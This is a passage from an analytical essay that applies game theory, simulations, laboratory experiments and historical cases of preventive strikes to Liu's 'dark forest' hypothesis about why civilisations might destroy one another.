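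changkun also proves that a little uncertainty about q can decide which equilibrium occurs. Suppose each side estimates q with a small error. A side whose estimate is exactly at the borderline thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it faces the even odds that define risk dominance. Given fairly broad initial uncertainty about q, both sides strike when their estimates are clearly above (1 − π)/2 and wait when they are clearly below it.

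The formula assumes both sides have equally good weapons, but the same steps work for a leader and a weaker challenger. Suppose the leader's strikes succeed 80% of the time and the challenger's 20%. If strikes are free, the leader's threshold is 20% and the challenger's is 80%, so the leader is much more willing to strike out of fear. If a strike costs 5% of M, the leader's threshold rises to 45%, because such a weak rival would probably fail to destroy it anyway. If the challenger then raises its success rate to 50% while the leader's stays at 80%, the leader's threshold drops to 30%. The challenger's growth thus makes the leader more willing to strike, even if the challenger's intentions have not changed.

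### Why suspicion need not spiral

Liu's chain of suspicion seems to rule out restraint. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the other civilisation is hostile. Even if it is peaceful, it might strike because it sees the same 10% risk in us. Adding 10% of the remaining 90% brings the danger to 19%. Repeating the step gives 27%, then 34%, and the danger passes 90% after 21 steps. changkun's own essay used this argument until a revision in September 2026.

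A civilisation strikes only if the risk it sees is above its threshold, so one that sees a 10% risk and has a 30% threshold will not strike at all, rather than striking 10% of the time. The danger then stays at 10% at the second step, and at every further level of suspicion the two sides consider. If the base threat is above the threshold, everyone strikes at the first step. Schelling found the same all-or-nothing result.

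The chain can stop partway if civilisations have different thresholds. Suppose π = 0.1, and four-fifths of peaceful civilisations strike only if the danger is above 30%, while the other fifth strike at anything above 5%. The nervous fifth raise the danger to 28%, which is too low for the rest to strike, so the chain stops. If a quarter are nervous instead, the danger reaches 32.5% and the rest strike too. For the chain to reach certainty from any starting point, as in the original argument, some peaceful civilisations must be willing to strike at almost no danger, and the rest must have thresholds spread all the way up the scale. Liu's two axioms don't imply this.

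### Counting future growth as hostility

Fast growth enters changkun's model through the base threat. Suppose again that q = 0.7 and that the rival has a 10% chance of being hostile now. Restraint can hold, because 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.3. Now suppose that a peaceful rival also has a 25% chance of growing into a lethal threat before anyone can check on it. The base threat becomes

π = 1 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.325.

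This is above 0.3, so striking is now the only equilibrium. Waiting is best only if the chance that a peaceful rival strikes out of fear is low enough. The table shows the highest such chance for each base threat.

| Strike success, q | Threshold, 1 − q | Fear restraint can withstand if π = 0.1 | Fear restraint can withstand if π = 0.325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 67% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 56% | 41% |
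| 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 22% | None: both strike |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 11% | None: both strike |

Striking is risk-dominant where the figure is below 50%. At q = 0.4, the added threat from growth is enough to make striking safer than restraint.

The weak point is still changkun's assumption that every rival able to destroy others will try to, and the example is quite sensitive to it. If only half of the peaceful rivals that became powerful would then attack, π would be about 0.21 and restraint could hold. Restraint would be impossible only if about 89% or more of them would attack.

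The model also adds the risk that a rival will strike today to the risk that it might become dangerous in ten years, as if both belonged to the same moment. A leader with a preventive motive, which fears the rival's future growth, can often watch for another year before deciding. Combining the two risks makes more sense when the leader has no chance to look again, as between distant stars.

### A simulation with two levels of reasoning

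In Kuusela and Roy's simulation, a weak civilisation on an S-shaped growth path may surpass a strong one, and the civilisations reason about each other's motives. At the first level of reasoning, a civilisation assumes that its rival acts at random. At the second, it assumes that its rival makes the best choice it can while believing that everyone else acts at random.

When attacking carried no penalty, attacks always happened at both levels. When it carried a penalty, meant mainly to represent moral reluctance, the strong civilisation still attacked at the first level, more often the surer it was of being surpassed. At the second level, it never attacked if it knew that its rival was equally reluctant. Once ahead, a rival that reasons gains nothing by accepting the penalty to destroy a neighbour too weak to threaten it, whereas a rival that acts at random is still dangerous.

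Attacks returned when second-level civilisations were unsure whether their rival shared this reluctance. The attack rates of up to 23% given earlier, which have wide margins of error, come from these cases. Here, the extra level of reasoning ended the attacks when motives were known, although according to the paper's title, higher-order reasoning makes the trap worse.

Civilisations in the simulation see each other as they are now, though with some error, and their attacks land at once. The simulation therefore tests the effects of growth and mistrust but not of old information.

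### What the challenger can do

A challenger can try to avoid notice. In Kuusela and Roy's simulation, the weak civilisation chose to hide in 31% to 50% of runs when it was unsure of the strong one's motives, and in at most 8% when it knew that both disliked attacking. changkun finds that the case for hiding is much more robust than the case for striking. Suppose broadcasting raises a civilisation's chance of being found from 1% to 5%. If 10% of finders are hostile and their strikes succeed 70% of the time, broadcasting adds a 0.28% chance of destruction. Hiding is better unless the benefits of contact plus the burden of hiding exceed 0.28% of the value of survival. Hiding can therefore be better even if only a few civilisations are hostile and the peaceful ones do not fear each other.

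Hiding is less useful to a challenger the leader already knows about. As the Iraq case showed, a leader that cannot see whether its rival is arming may attack on suspicion alone.

The challenger can instead try to prove that it is peaceful. A declaration proves nothing, so it has to give something up. In changkun's simplest model, a signal distinguishes peaceful challengers from hostile ones if a peaceful challenger loses no more by sending it than the leader's trust is worth, and a hostile one loses at least that much. Suppose trust is worth 20, and a peaceful challenger would lose 10 by giving up certain weapons, while a hostile one, which planned to use them, would lose 30. Only the peaceful challenger will disarm, so the leader can believe the signal. But if the hostile challenger would lose only 15, it will disarm too, and the leader will learn nothing. This is a serious problem when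 survival depends on trust, because even a hostile challenger would give up a great deal for a few more years to grow.

Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, concludes that a rising state does not help itself by spending money just to show good intentions. Public promises that would be politically damaging to break can help, as can limits on the state's own gain in power. Both work by changing what the rising state will be able or willing to do later, so the leader does not have to guess its motives. In the example with q = 0.7, restraint becomes possible again if the challenger limits its growth enough to lower its chance of becoming a lethal threat from 25% to 22%.

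Reassurance of this kind is not enough if q is above one half, because striking is then risk-dominant even when the base threat is close to zero. To make restraint the safer choice, the two sides also have to make strikes less likely to succeed. Schelling points out that a side can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack. In his example, one side has a 20% chance of attacking against its better judgement and the other has a 60% chance. The side with the 20% chance attacks in self-defence, and both end up with 0. If it were visibly unable to achieve surprise, it would wait, and would get 0.08 while its rival got 0.56. It might even benefit from improving its rival's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where one should buy the other's padlock if the other cannot afford it.

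Talking can also help, although it cannot expose a hostile rival. Schelling notes that if both sides know the basic risks and these are low enough, neither has a reason to break an informal agreement to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström report that communication can restore trust when actions are strategic complements, meaning that each side is more inclined to act aggressively if it expects the other to. But hostile third parties can also use messages to set off a spiral of fear in such disputes.

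A rising state may also use threats to demand more. Fuerst's model predicts this when the coming shift in power is small compared with the losses from preventive action, because the declining state then has no good reason to attack. Baliga and Sjöström's results similarly suggest that looking weak invites demands if war would bring heavy losses, but that a show of toughness may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent if losses would be light and moving first is a large advantage.

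Fuerst illustrates the choices with three cases. Between 1949 and 1955, West Germany reassured France, which then accepted limited German rearmament. Between 1933 and 1938, Germany exploited France's unwillingness to act by remilitarising the Rhineland and annexing the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Egypt did neither between 1952 and 1956. According to Fuerst, domestic politics made its government unwilling to reassure Israel, which attacked in the Sinai in 1956. The cases show that a rising state's behaviour can affect whether the other side strikes, but three cases are too few to support Fuerst's broader claim that successful reassurance is common.

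## Failed strikes, retaliation and unseen witnesses

In the two-party model of the last section, a strike either destroys its target or leaves it able to send one reply, and nobody else is watching. A real strike may destroy most of its target but leave survivors who rebuild. A third party may also see the attack and conclude that the attacker is too dangerous to leave alone. Korhonen argues that any civilisation with reason to fear its neighbours also has reason to fear the consequences of striking them first.

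### What an attacker has to get right

Disarming a victim is harder than hurting an attacker in return. A second strike, or retaliation by whatever survives, only has to do more damage than the attacker will accept. Korhonen cites a study of American and Russian nuclear forces that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the population, so Korhonen suggests that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of a civilisation may be enough to deter it.

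Survivors make even a devastating strike unreliable. They know from the attack that they have a deadly enemy, and they have time to recover. Korhonen says that 5,000 survivors growing by 1% a year would number seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years at 1%, or 700 at 2%, but either is a short respite for an attacker that wanted lasting safety. Korhonen accepts that the survivors might never be able to retaliate, or might prefer not to draw attention to themselves. The attacker can't count on this, and leaving automated sentinels behind to hunt survivors would take far more resources.

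An attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies all the essential targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no witness able and willing to attack it. Korhonen multiplies the probabilities of these four conditions:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness acts).

If the attacker is 95% sure of each condition, it still has an 18.5% chance of being attacked in return. At 90%, the chance is 34%. To bring that chance down to 1%, the attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of each condition.

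The formula probably overstates the danger of striking first, because it assumes that every failed strike is punished, although survivors may strike back and miss. It also leaves out the danger of waiting. By Korhonen's numbers a first strike is risky, but a leader that sees a 40% chance that its challenger will eventually destroy it would rather take an 18.5% risk of punishment.

### When the victim is too weak to reply

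Korhonen concedes that the technological gap may be so large that the victim cannot retaliate effectively. The median rocky planet in the galaxy is probably 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, so some civilisations could have an enormous head start. Korhonen answers that these civilisations would have no reason to attack, because destroying a neighbour that can never threaten them would not make them safer and would end any chance of trade or cooperation.

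This answer works only if the gap is permanent. A fast-growing challenger may be unable to retaliate today but still overtake the leader later, which gives the leader a preventive motive.

The threshold for striking shows how much a large lead reduces the risk of retaliation. Suppose that the leader's strikes succeed with probability R/(R + 1) and the challenger's with probability 1/(R + 1). As before, M is the loss from being destroyed and K is the cost of a strike. The leader should strike if it puts its chance of being struck above

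1/(R + 1) + (R + 1)K/M.

| Capability ratio, R | Threshold if K is 0.05% of M | Threshold if K is 5% of M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 17% | 47% |
| 50 | 5% | Never strikes |

If the penalty for striking is small, a large lead makes the leader much more willing to strike, because its strike will almost certainly succeed and any retaliation will almost certainly fail. If the penalty is large, a leader with R = 50 never attacks, because the challenger has only a 2% chance of destroying it anyway.

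Growth removes this restraint. Suppose the leader expects the challenger to catch up before attacking, so that the challenger's strike would succeed half the time. Striking now carries only a tiny risk of retaliation, because the challenger is still weak. Even with the expensive strike, the leader's threshold is then about 10%, though without growth it would never strike. Retaliation deters attacks on an equal much better than attacks on a weak challenger that may become one.

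### Witnesses

A victim too weak to defend itself may still have friends, or neighbours who draw their own conclusions from an attack. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are colonies or other relatives of the victim or the attacker. They would learn of the attack late, giving the attacker time to prepare, but the attacker might know nothing about their strength.

If civilisations are far apart, the victim has centuries to build defences and found colonies before the strike arrives. The victim has less time if they are close together, but the attack is likely to have more witnesses. An easy target may also be bait. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilisation might imitate a primitive one to find out which of its neighbours are hostile.

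Even unlikely punishment by witnesses can affect the decision. In the earlier example with free strikes that succeed 70% of the time, the threshold for striking was 30%. Adding two witnesses, each with a 5% chance of seeing a strike and destroying the attacker for it, raises the threshold to 41%. With 19 such witnesses, even a civilisation that is certain to be struck should wait, because striking is more likely than waiting to get it destroyed. changkun proves more generally that each extra witness or ally of the victim makes striking less attractive, and that enough allies make waiting better whatever the other side does.

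But witnesses may not want to act, because attacking a proven aggressor is dangerous and each may hope that another will do it. Navarro and Pereau study this problem for a group of civilisations that have all found the same target. One strike is enough, and each would rather another made it. Dam reports that the chance of at least one strike approaches 1 − c/v as the group grows, where c is what a civilisation loses by striking and v is the benefit. If c is a fifth of v, the chance is 96% with two civilisations and falls towards 80% with very many. If witnesses to an attack reason the same way, a large group is slightly less likely to respond than a pair.

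Dam cites a model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) in which two groups may fight because each fears a surprise attack. In this model, the promise of outside intervention makes peace easier to sustain, even if the intervention is delayed.

### Two simulated universes

changkun tests the effects of retaliation and exposure in two simulations. In both, light and strikes take time to travel, a failed strike lets the target strike back, and any strike may reveal the attacker's location to everyone else.

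In the first simulation, each of a hundred civilisations inherits whether it broadcasts or hides, and whether it strikes whatever it finds or leaves it alone. A tenth are hostile and always strike. When a civilisation dies, a copy of a survivor replaces it, occasionally with a mutation, and survivors with more peaceful contacts leave more copies. When strikes succeeded 70% of the time, the share of civilisations that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5% in every run. Among civilisations that were not hostile, the share that struck whatever they found also fell, to at most 2%.

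This is surprising, because the two-party model makes striking risk-dominant at these settings. That model, however, assumes that each side has found the other. In the simulation, most victims had not noticed their attacker and so were no immediate danger to it. Striking them gained the attacker little, while failed strikes and exposure did it considerable harm. Striking survived only when 30% of civilisations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95% of the time and no third party could see the strikes. Even then, it became the majority habit in only four of twelve runs.

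The second simulation lets civilisations grow, learn from the strikes they see and calculate whether to attack. As mentioned earlier, sudden jumps in growth doubled first strikes by non-hostile civilisations, from 18% to 36% of those they found. The decision to strike depended very heavily on size:

| Size of the civilisation found | Share struck first |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
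| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Larger | 0% |

Fear of retaliation therefore protected equals but did little for the weak. This happened even when there were no hostile civilisations, with an overall rate of 37%. Only 13% of newcomers lived for 100 steps. They started out believing that strikes were rare, so they broadcast, and most died before finding anyone.

The overall rate of first strikes fell from 36% to 14% when each strike had a 60% chance of exposing the attacker to everyone else. It also fell to 14% when civilisations could not learn from the strikes they saw, which suggests that seeing others attack made them more likely to attack.

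These rates depend on a strike setting the attacker back by only 0.05% of what it would lose by going extinct. changkun also leaves out alliances, so weak civilisations can't combine against a strong attacker, and no civilisation can move away. Those two choices probably make attacks on the weak look safer than they would be. The first simulation leaves out growth and differences in strength, which give a leader its main reason to strike, so its peaceful result is weak evidence of how a leader would act when facing a rising challenger.

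### When nobody knows who else is there

Korhonen and changkun both have to make assumptions about the witnesses. Dam asks how far a civilisation can rely on what it knows about one neighbour when it can't know who else is nearby. Ten of the sixteen treatments Dam compares assume that every party is known. These ten include the models by Powell and Krainin and the simulation by Kuusela and Roy.

In Dam's model, time runs in steps. A civilisation that has found a neighbour can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, and it wants to survive for as long as possible. Suppose that one action gives it more expected time than another if no unseen party acts. Three quantities determine how much doubt about unseen parties this advantage can withstand:

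- m is the advantage, measured as the extra number of steps that the civilisation expects to survive.
- n is the number of later steps it takes into account.
- a is its chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks or helps it.

An unseen party could reverse the advantage most by destroying the civilisation after the better action and protecting it after the other one. It cannot reply in time to affect the first step, which the civilisation survives with probability a. It can affect the remaining n − 1 steps, so taking the better action can leave the civilisation with almost a(n − 1) fewer expected steps.

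Let w be the chance that an unseen party acts, by attacking or helping the civilisation or by striking its neighbour. The better action gains m with probability 1 − w and loses at most a(n − 1) with probability w. It stays better, whatever else the civilisation believes, as long as (1 − w)m is at least w × a(n − 1), which means that w is at most

m / (m + a(n − 1)).

Dam applies this to an apparently easy case for striking. The neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step, with a 99% chance of success each time. A strike against it has a 90% chance of success, and a is 0.9. Over two later steps, striking gives the civilisation 2.63 expected steps and doing nothing gives 1.91, so m is 0.72 and the threshold is 0.445. Over six later steps, m rises to 2.98, but the threshold falls to 0.398 because an unseen party can affect more steps. Over two hundred later steps, the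 threshold is 0.039.

Striking may still be right if the chance of an unseen party acting is above the threshold. But the civilisation then needs some idea of what unseen parties would do, because at least one possible belief about them makes the other action better.

The limit is less strict if unseen parties are too far away to respond quickly. If their earliest possible reply lands in step D, they can affect only n − D steps, and a(n − D) replaces a(n − 1) in the formula. For the aggressor over six later steps, the thresholds are:

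| Earliest reply, D | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.398 |
| Step 2 | 0.453 |
| Step 3 | 0.525 |
| Step 4 | 0.623 |
| Step 5 | 0.768 |

Distant witnesses therefore matter less to a civilisation that cares only about the next few steps, but it can't be sure that all witnesses are distant. So Dam treats the first row as the only one a civilisation can safely use. In that row, the threshold is below one half for every action.

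The very low threshold over two hundred steps depends on the unusual possibility that a stranger might protect the civilisation almost perfectly for the whole period. If strangers can attack but never help, the aggressor thresholds are 0.471 over two later steps, 0.473 over six and 0.474 over two hundred, so a long horizon no longer weakens the case for striking. Ruling out help affects collaboration even more. With a neighbour known to be a reliable partner, it raises the threshold for collaborating instead of doing nothing from 0.459 to 0.85 over sixty later steps.

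### Why Dam recommends neither striking nor restraint

Dam's model lets an unseen witness respond to any action. The witness might punish a civilisation for attacking, but it might also attack one for doing nothing or leave one alone because it struck. The possibility of being watched therefore doesn't necessarily favour restraint.

Dam shows that the second possibility does not require the stranger to be afraid. Suppose a civilisation is deciding whether to strike its neighbour, and a strong hostile civilisation with a single attack to use has already found it. A weak hostile civilisation will find this target only if the target gives itself away by striking. If it does, the weak attacker gets there first, so the strong attacker has a smaller chance of finding the target still alive and prefers to use its attack elsewhere. The target then faces an attacker that succeeds 10% of the time instead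 of one that succeeds 99% of the time. In Dam's example, the target expects to survive for 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

This sequence is possible but contrived, and a civilisation need not consider it as likely as the simpler danger that a strike draws attention. Dam's threshold allows for every possible belief, however strange, but a civilisation with a reasonable estimate of what strangers would do can still choose the action with the best expected result. Dam also cites Chao Yu, who argued in 2015 that a discoverer should reduce contact instead of attacking, because more advanced civilisations may be watching. That advice depends on Yu's view of how the watchers would behave, and Dam's model does not specify their behaviour.

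Dam's results do not apply to a civilisation that knows all but one of its options would destroy it. They also apply less to rivals on Earth, who know most of the other parties that could respond but may not know what those parties would do.

### Would many civilisations restrain an attacker?

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, compare first contact with the Cold War. In their two-player game, as Dam summarises it, war is risk-dominant, although they warn that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that this game has too few players. If humans found a civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more that they had not seen. Something may then be stopping these civilisations from attacking. If both sides draw this conclusion, neither has much reason to strike out of fear.

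This could change the decision. Suppose humans think there is a 50% chance that most civilisations attack whatever they find and a 50% chance that something restrains them. A neighbour would have a 50% chance of striking in the first case and 5% in the second, so the base threat is 27.5%. Suppose also that a neighbour had a 30% chance of surviving long enough to be seen in the first case and 90% in the second. Seeing a neighbour then raises the probability of restraint to 75% and lowers the base threat to about 16%. If strikes are free and succeed 80% of the time, this takes the threat below the 20% threshold, so mutual restraint becomes possible.

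Jebari and Asker leave open what keeps civilisations from attacking each other, and the strength of the argument depends on it. Two civilisations that have just met are fairly safe if civilisations hold back because others would punish an attack, or because attacks rarely work. But if they have survived only because they are hard to find, they lost that protection when they met.

The blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, doubts that hiding is possible. Space is mostly transparent, and a civilisation able to destroy others across it could presumably also build powerful telescopes. If such civilisations wanted to destroy everyone else, they could search every star, and human survival suggests that they have not done so. Distance weakens this argument, because human radio signals have travelled only a little over a hundred light years. But the Earth has shown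 signs of life for far longer, and Korhonen points out that attackers searching for living planets should have found it already.

Smith also asks who would carry out the exterminations if every civilisation were hiding. In changkun's second simulation, the hidden civilisations do much of it. A median of only 10% of established civilisations broadcast, yet civilisations that weren't hostile still struck more than a third of the ones they found. They could do this because many strikes did not reveal the attacker. Smith's doubts are more convincing if a strike powerful enough to destroy a civilisation would be visible to everyone nearby.

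Smith accepts that fear of one genocidal civilisation could lead all the others to hide. It doesn't follow that they should become genocidal too, and Smith sees the step from hiding to genocide as the main difference between Liu's version and earlier science fiction about silent aliens.

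## What history and experiments show

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the odds of winning, the losses from fighting and the size of a shift in power, and watch whether people strike first. But the stakes are only a few dollars, and most of the players are students. Historical cases involve real stakes, but there are few of them, and they differ from one another in many ways at once.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

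In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) turned the commitment problem into a game between a rising player and a declining one. In each of two stages, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepts it or fights. A fight ends the game. The winner takes all 20 tokens, including any already divided, and each side loses 5. The declining player wins a fight 80% of the time in the first stage but only 30% in the second. The rising player cannot attack, so the declining player has no attack to pre-empt.

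Fighting is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player in the first stage, but only 1 in the second. A declining player who already has 10 tokens will therefore not fight in the second stage, so the rising player can safely offer nothing then. Because peace is worth at most 10 tokens to the declining player, theory predicts a fight in the first stage of every game.

In all, 470 students in Nanjing each played 20 rounds of one of seven versions of the game. In one version, the declining player starts with a 70% chance of winning, which makes an immediate fight worth 9 tokens, so the rising player can offer enough to prevent it. In another, the rising player's offer for the second stage is binding. A third lets the players exchange messages for two minutes before each round, and a fourth keeps the same partners and roles throughout. The last two change the loss from fighting, to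 9 tokens in one and 1 token in the other.

| Version | Value of fighting at once | Theory predicts | Fought in first stage | Fought when offered all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | War | 57% | 47% |
| Smaller shift | 9 | Peace | 41% | 25% |
| Binding offers | 11 | Peace | 44% | – |
| Messages | 11 | War | 29% | 23% |
| Same partner | 11 | War | 37% | 33% |
| Fighting costs 9 | 7 | Peace | 27% | 8% |
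| Fighting costs 1 | 15 | War | 72% | 65% |

War was rarer when the shift in power was smaller, when offers were binding and when fighting cost more, as theory predicts. But the differences were much smaller than predicted, because in theory these changes take war from always happening to never happening. Players who could exchange messages also fought less often than those in the smaller-shift version, where theory predicts peace.

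Caution may explain much of the peace in the baseline version. A player who fights has an 80% chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20% chance of losing 5. That is a large risk to take for an average of only one token more than a certain 10. An offer of 10 followed by nothing also divides the 20 tokens equally, and Abbink and colleagues suspect that many players accepted it because it seemed fair. Fairness mattered less when fighting was worth 15 tokens, as most players then fought even if they were offered all 10.

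Some of the unexpected wars followed poor offers. In the smaller-shift version, an offer of 9 tokens should have prevented war, but rising players offered that much only about half the time. When offers were binding, 42% of rising players' total offers were below the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from a fight. Declining players fought after 60% of these offers and 32% of better ones. The power to commit did not help rising players, who earned an average of 3.6 tokens with it and 3.7 without it, but it raised declining players' average earnings from 10.2 to 11.8.

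Messages reduced war by 28 percentage points, more than twice as much as binding offers did. Many pairs that could talk seem to have agreed on 5 tokens in each stage. With messages, declining players rejected a first offer of 5 only 31% of the time, compared with 66% in the baseline version, although accepting it meant trusting a promise that the rising player had no material reason to keep. In every version, the rising player also announced a planned second offer on the screen, but this made no measurable difference unless the plan was binding.

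The cost of fighting had a larger effect here than in the running example. Waiting is worth at most 10 tokens whatever fighting costs, so each extra token of cost makes striking a full token less attractive. When fighting cost 9 tokens, war almost disappeared in the later rounds. Abbink and colleagues point out the awkward implication that building more destructive weapons might help keep the peace.

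Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered a follow-up experiment that adds trade and sanctions. They expect war when trade is moderate, where the rising side gains a lot of power but sanctions are still weak. When trade is high, they expect the threat of severe sanctions to restrain the rising side and keep the peace.

### Patience and fear

The bargaining model also predicts that a patient leader is more likely to strike. Tingley tested this with 72 subjects in *The Dark Side of the Future*. The rising player's chance of winning a fight went up from 30% to 70% after the first period, and fighting cost each player a fifth of one period's prize. The game had either a 30% or a 70% chance of continuing after each period. A higher chance of continuing makes the future matter more, as a higher discount factor does. Theory predicts peace when the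 chance of continuing is 30% and war when it is 70%.

Once subjects had some experience, they rejected 51% of first offers when the game was likely to end soon and 63% when it was likely to continue. The difference is in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce one at least this large about 8% of the time. Almost everyone rejected offers of less than half. Among the remaining offers, the rejection rates were 45% and 61%, which is stronger evidence of the effect. Tingley notes that McBride and Skaperdas independently found the same effect using a different model. Like the Nanjing players, these subjects responded to the incentives but often fought when theory predicted peace.

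Another series of experiments isolates the pre-emptive motive. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, paired strangers and gave each person 1,500 yen and a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other person lost 1,000 yen and the ability to strike. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Nobody could make money by attacking, so the only selfish reason to press was fear that the other would.

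Nearly half of the players attacked. When the other side had no working button, only one player in 26 did, so spite explains very little of the result.

Suppose that both players are equally quick and that the other player will press with probability b. A player who waits ends up with 1,500 − 1,000b yen on average, and one who presses ends up with 1,400 − 450b yen, so pressing is better if b is above 18%. Almost half of the players pressed, so those who pressed out of fear had good reason to.

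Two later experiments used different amounts. In both, pressing first again cost 100 yen.

| Experiment | Starting money | Victim's loss | Pressing is better if b is above | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | Nearly 50% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* | 500 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |

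Striking is risk-dominant in all three games because the threshold is below 50%, but at least half of the players held back each time, so risk dominance is a poor guide to what any one person will do. In the 2017 experiment, so few players attacked that attacking was not worthwhile. People also differed greatly in how readily they struck, with 30% of the men in that experiment pressing the button and 5% of the women. This matters because a nervous minority can make everyone else strike if it is large enough, as the earlier examples of the chain of suspicion show.

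Mifune and colleagues also tested groups of three, which had five minutes to discuss what to do. Groups facing a single person attacked most often, about twice as often as individuals facing each other. The researchers had expected people to attack more often when they faced a group, and they proposed two explanations only after seeing the results. The groups may have thought a lone opponent would be afraid of them and might attack for that reason, which is the fear of the other side's fear that Liu describes. They may also have attacked more because a group had three times as much to lose in total.

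### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew the Soviet Union was trying to build them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any non-allied country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, urged Western governments to press their demands before the Soviets had a bomb. Russell and Churchill hoped the threat would be enough to settle the terms while the West was strong, although a stronger Soviet Union could later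 have broken the agreement.

In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union might test an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, and an American weather plane collected radioactive debris from the test on September 3. On September 20 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date in a memorandum. President Truman announced the test on September 23.

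The information delay for the first Soviet nuclear test was only five days. The forecast of Soviet growth was much less accurate. The CIA had expected the Soviets to need about five more years to build a bomb, but they took fourteen months. A leader that planned to strike a year before the most probable date would have acted in 1952, when the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

The United States had a huge technological lead but no reliable way to disarm its rival. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and it knew little about where the Soviet atomic plants were. In May 1949, a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender, and the Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe. In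 terms of the earlier models, the capability ratio was high but strike success was low. A decision also seemed less urgent because the atomic monopoly was expected to last for years, and many Americans thought it wrong to start a war.

Public calls for preventive war grew louder in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test had ended the American monopoly. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for similar talk. Truman rejected the idea in a broadcast that September, calling preventive war a weapon of dictators. The timing fits the theory, because the test showed that the Soviet Union was growing faster than expected, and the United States still had many more bombs. But military weakness, misplaced confidence and moral objections all favoured restraint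 before the test, and we cannot tell from this one case which mattered most.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel to the models, because in many of them a stronger state tried to stop one source of a rival's future power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen since 1941, all against countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars that began for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of the Bushehr power plant in Iran in the 1980s.

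On June 7, 1981, Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor near Baghdad. Israel's information about the reactor was nearly up to date. France was supplying it for civilian use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for inspecting it, but Iraq's intentions for it were uncertain. Israel also had a deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over the area. The capability ratio would have changed little that year, but a strike would have become much harder to justify as soon as the reactor started.

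The raid destroyed the reactor but may have hastened the weapons programme. Iraq replaced a visible programme under inspection with a more determined effort to enrich uranium in secret, and it was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991. American bombers missed some of the sites in that war because, as Fuhrmann reports, the United States did not know they existed or where they were. Nobody knows how quickly Iraq would have moved towards a bomb if the reactor had survived, so the raid's net effect remains in dispute.

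The information delay was much longer in Syria. According to American officials, Syria began building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help in about 2001. Israel obtained photographs from inside the building in early 2007, about six years into construction, and bombed it that September, before the reactor could start running. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but much less sure that it was part of a weapons programme, since nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush thought the reactor would be easy to bomb, but had refused to do so because he expected a political backlash against an attack without warning.

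Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built another reactor. The strike seems to have stopped the programme, or at least this way of getting a bomb. But Syria depended on foreign help, the strike hit its only known reactor, and civil war began less than four years later, so the strike alone does not explain why Syria did not rebuild.

Iran had a much larger and more dispersed programme when Israel attacked it on June 13, 2025. The United States bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Inspectors were still visiting declared sites, so information about Iran's uranium was only weeks old. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran's intentions were harder to judge. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

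The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's enrichment equipment but also left outsiders knowing less about what remained. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, less than nine months after the first war began, which suggests they did not think the earlier strikes had removed the danger for long.

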